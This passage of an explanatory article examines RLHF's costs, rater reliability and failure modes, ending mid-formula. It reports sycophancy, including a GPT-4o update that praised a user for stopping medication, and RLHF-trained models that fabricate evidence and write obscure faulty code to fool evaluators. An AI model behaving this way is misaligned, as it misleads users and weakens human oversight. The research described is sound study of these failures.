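# RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique: what it costs, how far its gains hold and where it fails

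## What RLHF is and why it was called a low-tax technique

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare several responses to the same request, a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which response they would prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. RLHF is the best-known form of preference-based fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model on judgments of which output is better. Researchers developed it for simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and applied it to text summaries from 2019.

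In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to train its language model GPT-3 to respond to general requests, and called the result InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called their results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". They call a model aligned if it acts as its user intends. A tax is an extra cost of getting it to do so. The phrase therefore claims both that RLHF is cheap and that it produces alignment. Either claim could be true without the other. Training might cheaply produce answers that please the people who judge them but aren't true, or it might produce a well-behaved model at a cost no company would accept.

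### Why a text predictor does not follow instructions

A large language model is first trained to predict text. During this stage, called pretraining, it processes a vast body of web pages and books, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters so that it gives a high probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next, given the tokens before it. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, was trained this way. The training objective is the same for a request as for any other text.

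Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, illustrated the problem for Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*. A user who asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old may get back a string of similar requests. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022), which announced InstructGPT, includes a real case. GPT-3 continued the request with four more, on gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, while InstructGPT began to tell the story of people going to the moon. GPT-3's continuation is a reasonable enough prediction, since such a request could well appear in a list of exercises.

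GPT-3 could often do a task when the user phrased the request carefully, for instance by including a few worked examples (a few-shot prompt). OpenAI therefore described the new training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. The training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so it could teach few new abilities. This view explains how so little training could change behaviour so much, but it also implies that RLHF at this scale can do little for a model that lacks the underlying ability.

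### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on a test page. The labelers had to write prompts themselves for the earliest versions, because customers of plain GPT-3 seldom wrote instructions.

The pipeline began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers wrote the responses they would want to see, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate these demonstrations, about 13,000 in all. SFT keeps the next-token objective of pretraining and changes only the text. Ouyang and colleagues ran 16 passes over the data. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting unseen demonstrations, but human ratings of its answers kept improving, so how well it predicted demonstrations was a poor guide to what people liked.

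Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The reward model was trained on these pairs. It is a language model with 6 billion parameters whose last layer outputs a single score for a whole response instead of next-token probabilities.

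To get from scores to preferences, the reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry rule, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the response with score $r_1$ is

$$P = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose that one response scores 2 and another scores 1. The gap is 1, so the rule predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it at the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations.

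Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, $\theta$, to make a loss as small as possible on average over all prompts. For one ranking of $K$ responses the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} -\ln \sigma(g), \qquad g = r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the other response, and $g$ the gap between their scores. $\sigma(g)$ is the reward model's probability for the labeler's choice. The fraction in front keeps a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. If the gap is 1 in favour of the response the labeler chose, the loss for that pair is 0.31; if it is 1 in favour of the other response, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore widens gaps that match the labelers' choices and shrinks or reverses those that don't. All pairs from one ranking go through training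 together, because when OpenAI shuffled them into one large pool, the same response kept coming back in different pairs and the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

In the last step the language model trains against the reward model by reinforcement learning. The model in training is now called the policy: a rule that gives each possible response a probability. It receives a customer's prompt, writes a response and gets a score, and the episode ends there. The algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the probability of responses that score better than expected, lowers the probability of the others, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. A further model of 6 billion parameters, the value function, supplies the expectation. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 such episodes on about 31,000 prompts, with no new human labels. They maximised the following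 objective:

$$E_{(x,y) \sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}} \left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim D_{pretrain}} \left[ \log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x) \right]$$

The policy is $\pi_\phi^{RL}$, and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the supervised model the policy started from. The term $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, which the policy is trained to increase.

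The term with $\beta$ subtracts a penalty when the policy gives its response a higher probability than the reference model does. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments. A policy that drifts far enough can find responses that score highly but that people would not like, a failure known as over-optimisation. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, so the logarithm has to reach 50 to cancel a gain of one point of reward. A coefficient this small still matters because the logarithm adds up over the tokens of a response. In a response of 100 tokens, it reaches 50 when the policy makes each token about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model does.

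The term with $\gamma$ rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, so that it keeps abilities that customer prompts do not exercise. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes. Ouyang and colleagues call the version with this term PPO-ptx and the version without it ($\gamma = 0$) PPO. The name InstructGPT normally refers to PPO-ptx.

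Developers can repeat the ranking and reinforcement steps, with labelers comparing responses from the newest policy. OpenAI did this only to a limited extent, and most of its comparisons were between responses from supervised models.

### What the labelers preferred

On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71% (±4 points). Two team members had each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot prompt, and the one chosen earned GPT-3 the highest reward score. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the two win rates correspond to gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9, so good prompting, which requires no training, closed roughly half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

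Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model isolates what rankings and reinforcement learning added to imitation. InstructGPT won 73% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, a gap of about 1. OpenAI also fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions, and InstructGPT beat them in 78% and 79% of comparisons, respectively. Those collections are mostly tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of what OpenAI's customers asked for.

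The result that attracted the most attention was that labelers preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

Evidence on the other parts of alignment is more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Two tests of social bias showed no improvement. These results are roughly what one would expect from a model that has learned to follow instructions, especially since OpenAI told labelers during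 training to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

### The alignment tax

The idea of an alignment tax is older than InstructGPT. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Language-model researchers took up the version in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which is the worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw, unaligned ones. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines it more broadly, as any additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. The broader definition is more useful here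 because a technique can leave a model's abilities intact and still be expensive.

Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the tax for a very light intervention. They placed 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, totaling 4,600 words, before each task. Small models wrote worse Python code as a result, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. Models of every size did slightly worse on Lambada, a test of word prediction. Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive interventions might still impose a tax, and described human feedback as "complex and potentially costly". InstructGPT was a test of that more intensive kind of intervention.

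In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the turn of 2023, Leike separated three kinds of tax. A performance tax is a loss of ability on some task compared with the unaligned model. It can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises scores. A development tax is the labour, compute and research effort that alignment takes. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between a pretrained model and a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 this was about nine months. By the time of the essay, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing data and code.

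Benchmark points are hard to compare with money, so Leike proposed expressing lost performance as extra compute at the time of use. If the aligned model matches the unaligned model on a task only if it writes two responses and keeps the better one (best-of-2), each answer takes twice the compute and the performance tax is 100%. If the model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks and a single response on the rest, it averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 responses per task, a tax of 30%. Leike writes 40% (4 × 10%), but that figure includes the one response the model would have written anyway.

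The conversion matters in practice. Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a supplier whose model is 10% cheaper to use. The conversion works only where more samples make up for the lost performance and something can pick out the best of them.

### The argument of 2022

With these terms in place, the case that Ouyang and colleagues made for RLHF comes down to five premises.

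1. The compute is small. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second.)
2. Users gain more from RLHF than from a model 100 times larger.
3. Developers can restore most of the abilities that RLHF damages, by mixing in pretraining data.
4. The trained behaviour generalises to tasks on which people gave little or no feedback, such as instructions in other languages and questions about code.
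5. Developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax, so alignment needs techniques whose tax is low.

The first and third premises imply that RLHF has a low tax, at least in compute and performance. The second adds that the money is well spent, since Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was a more cost-effective investment at the time than training larger ones, at least for the tasks their customers brought. Generalisation keeps the cost down as uses multiply, because people don't have to supervise every task, which no company could afford. The premise about adoption explains why this matters for safety. Christiano had distinguished between finding ways to pay the tax and finding ways to reduce it, and the case for RLHF is that it reduces the tax.

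The compute figures are the most reliable, but they cover only the two final training runs, which together used 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues say only that data collection and experiments cost "a fraction" of what GPT-3 had cost. A few months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) put the human labour at about 20,000 hours of feedback. Leike's guess of 5–20% is a share of total development cost, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.8%, but it suggests that compute was the smaller part of the cost of RLHF. The 1.8% figure also describes a model from 2022, and reinforcement learning has since become "a much bigger deal", as Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026).

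Leike supported the premise about adoption with the example of OpenAI's image model DALL·E 2. It launched with conservative safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses, and the competing Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer safeguards, spread more widely. He conceded that the products also differed in other ways. He also limited the premise, arguing that a developer can bear a much higher tax on AI systems it uses for alignment research, because those systems do not compete for customers. If such research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

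The argument also depends on two premises that the list does not state. One is that a company can hire people whose judgments match what it wants from the model, at a price that stays low as the tasks get harder. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2022 that RLHF assumes people can evaluate the model's work accurately, and that where they cannot, a model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. For that reason the company did not expect RLHF to be enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities or more.

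The low tax also depends on the algorithm working reliably. A training run of 60 petaflop/s-days uses little compute if it succeeds at the first attempt, but the total is much larger if it takes twenty. In the InstructGPT work, reward models with 175 billion parameters were unstable in training, which is one reason OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. Leike also noted that each stage of the pipeline typically needs some iteration and debugging.

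Even if all seven premises hold, whose intentions the model follows is still an open question. Ouyang and colleagues stated that their procedure aligns GPT-3 to the preferences expressed by a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and that they were not claiming to have found the right source of preferences. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers shaped the data through their prompts, and for most of the project these customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees.

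OpenAI also asked a separate group of labelers who had produced no training data to compare the models. These labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not simply fitted the tastes of the 40 people who produced the data. But the new labelers came from the same two vendors, so their preferences are little evidence of how the wider public would judge the models.

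## How reliable the human judgments are

The case for RLHF depends on the quality of the raters' judgments. The reward model receives each judgment only as a label, and errors can enter at every step in producing that label.

### From instructions to a label

Labelers who follow their instructions faithfully can pass on the mistakes in them. OpenAI's researchers gave the InstructGPT labelers written instructions that, among other things, asked them to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The finished model then hedged even on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned the labelers' preference for hedging.

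Raters also interpret words in the instructions differently. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each rater may apply their own reading consistently, so asking the same person twice would not reveal the difference.

OpenAI chose its contract labelers partly by how well they spotted harmful content in a test and partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a clear selection effect, since the procedure favours people who already judge as the researchers do. About half of the labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. More careful labeling will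 not remove differences between their values and those of other users.

Raters judge responses to prompts that someone else wrote, so they have to guess what that person wanted. OpenAI told labelers to skip prompts that were very unclear or needed expertise they lacked, but some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak. Companies often pay per example, which rewards cutting corners. Casper and colleagues add that raters' attention fades and that some workers now hand such jobs to chatbots.

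The interface records only the contractor's choice, so a considered decision between two good answers looks the same as a guess. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons, with no second person to check the choice.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points). A separate group of labelers, who produced no training data, agreed on 77.3% (±1.3 points), although they had not taken the screening test. In OpenAI's earlier project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time (±4 points), so careless contract work is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 73% is a little less than halfway from chance to full agreement.

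This limits how accurate a reward model can look. Suppose that in every pair there is one response that most raters would prefer, and that each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree if both pick it or both miss it:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.84$. Even a perfect reward model, which always chose the majority's favourite, would have an accuracy of only about 84% when measured against a single rater's labels. For the second group of labelers, $p$ is about 0.87.

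The calculation overstates the ceiling because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the opposite extreme, raters are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. Agreement of 73% then requires unanimity on 46% of pairs, because 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73. A perfect reward model would match the labels on those pairs and on half of the others, which is also 73%. The real ceiling for these labelers therefore lies between 73% and 84%.

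InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Accuracy on single labels can't show whether the models learned almost everything they could from the labels or fell more than ten points short of that.

A reward model can still be more reliable than the people who trained it, because it learns from many labels and their random errors partly cancel. Some disagreement is useful, because how evenly raters split indicates how close two responses are in quality. One label per pair can therefore be good enough, as long as the errors are random.

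### How much of the data is noise

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated error rates for five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look wrong given the rest of the data. It flagged 39% of 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 48% of samples in SHP, another large human-labelled collection. In HelpSteer, a dataset from Nvidia, it flagged only 3.6% of 28,264 samples.

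A label that Cleanlab flags may still be correct. Cleanlab compares each label with a model's prediction, so it flags many labels in any dataset that is hard to predict, for whatever reason. Pan and colleagues also treat each response separately, but an HH-RLHF label records only that one response beat another, so a mediocre response that beat a worse one can look mislabelled. HelpSteer avoids this problem by giving each response its own helpfulness score from 0 to 4. The difference between 39% and 3.6% probably reflects the type of label as well as how careful the raters were.

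Agreement between people offers a rough check on Cleanlab's 39% figure. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators about 63% of the time. The same reasoning that put InstructGPT's ceiling at 73–84% puts HH-RLHF's at about 63–75%, so between 25% and 37% of its labels would go against the majority. Cleanlab's figure is just above that range. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people recruited through Prolific to rejudge HH-RLHF pairs, and they matched the existing labels only 56% of the time.

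Wu's main experiment tested how firmly people hold such judgments. After choosing a response, participants had to justify the choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus, but then praised the rejected answer, which states that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is not an error rate, because real labelling contains no such trick and participants could not see the two responses side by side. But the result suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check on quality.

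Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which both use a 100-point scale. They counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent, and found this in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Some of the similar pairs in PluriHarms differ in meaning, but even among those that mean the same thing, 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

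These contradictions moved the average harm score in PluriHarms, which pure noise would not do. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

The consistent annotators were not necessarily right. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent because their scores have little room to differ, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Scoring a single item consistently is also harder than choosing consistently between two concrete answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ordinary comparisons probably rest on stable preferences. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. In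 their data, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not avoid it by hiring people with different traits.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

When raters' errors are random, a few extra labels make the result much more reliable. If each rater picks the majority's favourite with probability 0.84, a vote among three raters picks it 93% of the time and a vote among five 97%.

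Suppose that on some type of question raters choose the better response only 40% of the time, because the worse one is more flattering or sounds more certain. A majority vote among three raters would then be right 35% of the time, and among five, 32%. Adding raters therefore makes the wrong result more likely. Agreement statistics don't reveal the bias, because raters who share it agree with one another.

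Shared working conditions could create a bias of this sort. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress changes what raters reward, perhaps leading them to favour quick, strong emotional validation. The stress might come from the responses themselves or from other work, if the same people also label disturbing material. If it shifted judgments across the workforce in the same direction, averaging would not remove the bias, even if everyone worked alone. Correlated errors also reduce the information gained from adding raters. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.1, 40 raters provide only about as much information as eight independent ones, since 40/(1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 8.2.

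Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but have no measurements yet. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, with much less on people who rank chatbot responses.

Developers may not notice bad labels during training. When Wu randomly flipped 10% of the HH-RLHF labels and trained reward models on the result, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The damage also depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left most of the signal intact, while flipping the 30% that were the closest calls nearly destroyed it. Tired or uncertain raters are also likely to go wrong on close calls, and optimisation against the reward model can then amplify their mistakes.

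### Sycophancy

The best-documented bias of this kind is a preference for agreement. A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, for instance by accepting a false premise or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found this behaviour in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the preference data behind it, they found that people were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

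Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this preference carries over to the trained model. Take a prompt $x$ that contains a user's false belief, a response $y_1$ that endorses the belief and a response $y_0$ that corrects it. Let $P$ be the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The quantity that matters is the average log-odds over such pairs:

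$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry rule describes the raters correctly, responses that endorse the false belief get a higher average score from the reward model exactly when $B$ is positive. When $B$ is positive, a small amount of training against that reward model makes the policy endorse the belief more often.

Because $B$ averages log-odds, strong rejections weigh heavily. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Then $B$ = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the reward model favours correction. A mild preference for flattery therefore does no damage as long as raters reject the worst cases strongly enough.

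Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken suggestion or objection to factual questions, then generated 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, public reward models scored the endorsing responses higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic on those prompts, and the effect grew with the number of responses. On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, it made the model less sycophantic. Overall, though, the PPO-trained model in the experiment was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

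Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this, and an episode at OpenAI is consistent with it.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users shared examples of its extravagant praise, including one in which it congratulated someone for stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the changes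 "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

Users who press these buttons are judging replies to their own messages, as in the conjecture, but one incident that followed several simultaneous changes cannot confirm it. OpenAI's account is also partly encouraging for RLHF, since the company's existing reward signal was restraining the behaviour. The feedback that failed costs almost nothing to collect.

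The tests before release failed because the user trials measured approval, just as the new reward signal did, so they could not reveal that the approval was misplaced. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in the trials liked it and OpenAI released it.

Milder forms of the problem persist. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers in 4–11% of cases when asked "Are you sure?", although the question gave them no new information. The experiment could not examine the models' internals, so RLHF is a plausible but unproven cause. This matters for oversight because people supervise AI systems partly by questioning them, and they learn less from the answers if a model gives way whenever it is asked again.

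### When wrong answers become more convincing

In most cases of sycophancy, a careful rater could have spotted the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF also makes errors harder to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained the models, each with about 7 billion parameters, using PPO.

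They then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering and 10 students with experience in Python. These evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
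|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; votes by users of Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading; human judgments on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming; two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the last column only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. In the second setting, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

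Training made the models more persuasive. Both the untrained and trained models invented evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical and its arguments often contradicted themselves. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented quotations and statistics looked authoritative. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which its faulty programs passed.

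Several checks support this interpretation. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the setting, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. Evaluators also spent no less time on the trained model's outputs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

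The design also has limits. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so evaluators often had to rely on the model's argument. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues simulated a human rater by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with simple tests. The simulated verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The models were also small by 2026 standards. The experiment shows that ordinary RLHF can produce this effect, but it gives little idea of how large the effect is in current products.

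*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern in milder forms of deception. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but in a simulated marketplace it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

Wen and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal activity, a method that had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly. The classifier did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

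### Tractable and fundamental problems

How much these failures count against RLHF depends on whether better RLHF could fix them. Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if developers could reasonably address it by improving their RLHF methods, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They describe the line between the two as soft.

Casper and colleagues class three problems with human feedback as tractable: unrepresentative or malicious raters, careless mistakes, and raters who cannot see everything that matters. In one case of the third problem, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping the object. A second camera angle would have exposed this. Casper and colleagues class three other problems as fundamental: people judge difficult tasks poorly,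 models can mislead them, and limited budgets force a choice between more feedback and better feedback.

The problem with human judgments in Wen and colleagues' reading task is partly tractable and partly fundamental. Three to five people without a time limit had established the correct answers, so a company willing to pay for more time could have repaired most of the labels. But the evaluators' time limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain why errors rose. They rose because the model learned to exploit the difference between what is right and what looks right, which is the problem Casper and colleagues call fundamental.

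Some tasks are too hard for raters even when they have time. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Other tasks have no answer key. If a model proposes a research strategy whose results will take ten years to appear, nobody can measure how often raters approve bad proposals or repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment. On such tasks the label "fundamental" seems justified.

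Whether a problem is classified as fundamental or tractable depends on what counts as RLHF. If a program can check the output, as it can with many coding problems and formal proofs, developers can do without human judgment, but the training is then no longer RLHF. If an AI model points out possible errors and a person still makes the decision, the feedback remains human, and part of a fundamental problem becomes tractable to the extent that the model's help is useful.

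### Better raters, more labels and AI help

Hiring experts is the obvious way to make up for raters' missing knowledge, though experts cost far more than the contractors of 2022. But expertise does not prevent every error, and it does not settle differences in values or taste. The evaluators in the programming experiment knew Python well and still approved 48% of the trained model's wrong programs.

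Collecting several labels per item shows which comparisons are contested. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses this information in training. The method estimates the true preference for each pair from all the labels, uses these estimates to calculate how reliable each rater is, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Pairs on which reliable raters agree then receive more weight. The weight is $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1)$, where $s$ measures consensus from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weight rises with $s$. With equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote gives $s = 1$ and a 3–2 vote gives $s \approx 0.03$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the weights are 0.98 and 0.53, so an almost evenly divided vote still counts about half as much as a unanimous one.

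Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods that treat both votes alike. But their method measures a rater's reliability by agreement with the consensus it infers. If one rater notices a subtle error that the others miss, the method will tend to treat that rater as less reliable. It can reduce random noise, but it may reinforce a bias that the raters share.

Another option is to model disagreement instead of averaging it, for example by predicting how different groups would judge a response. This makes sense where people hold different values, but Ghafouri and colleagues warn against it where people have no opinion, as with the greeting that one person scored at 10, 50 and 100. They would discard such answers, rewrite the question where its wording drives the result, and model disagreement only where preferences stay stable. Full testing would be expensive, but showing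 raters a few items more than once would help separate these cases.

Developers can also correct a known bias more directly. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that lowers the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief, and they prove that it is the smallest change that keeps RLHF from increasing sycophancy. But applying it requires knowing which beliefs are false and reliably detecting when a response endorses them. This is feasible for trivia but much harder for the questions on which raters most need help.

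AI assistance is meant to help with those questions. A model can write a critique of a response, generate tests for a program, split a task into parts a person can check, or argue against another model while a person judges the debate. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that, with one exception, researchers had mostly not tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors. These errors matter most here because RLHF tends to remove the mistakes raters catch and leave the ones they miss.

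## What the judgments and the training cost

Most remedies for unreliable judgments cost money. Experts charge more than general contractors, careful reading takes longer than skimming, and a second judgment costs as much as the first. The low-tax claim of 2022 rested mainly on compute, which is the easiest cost to measure but was probably not the largest for InstructGPT.

### The price of a comparison

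Before anyone can compare responses, the developer needs prompts. OpenAI got most of InstructGPT's from customers at little cost, but specialised prompts may need a paid writer. The developer then pays people to compare responses, pays others to check the results, and usually pays a data company to recruit and manage everyone. Leaving prompts aside, the bill for the judgments is

$$C = N \times \frac{m}{60} \times w \times \frac{k\,u}{1-d}$$

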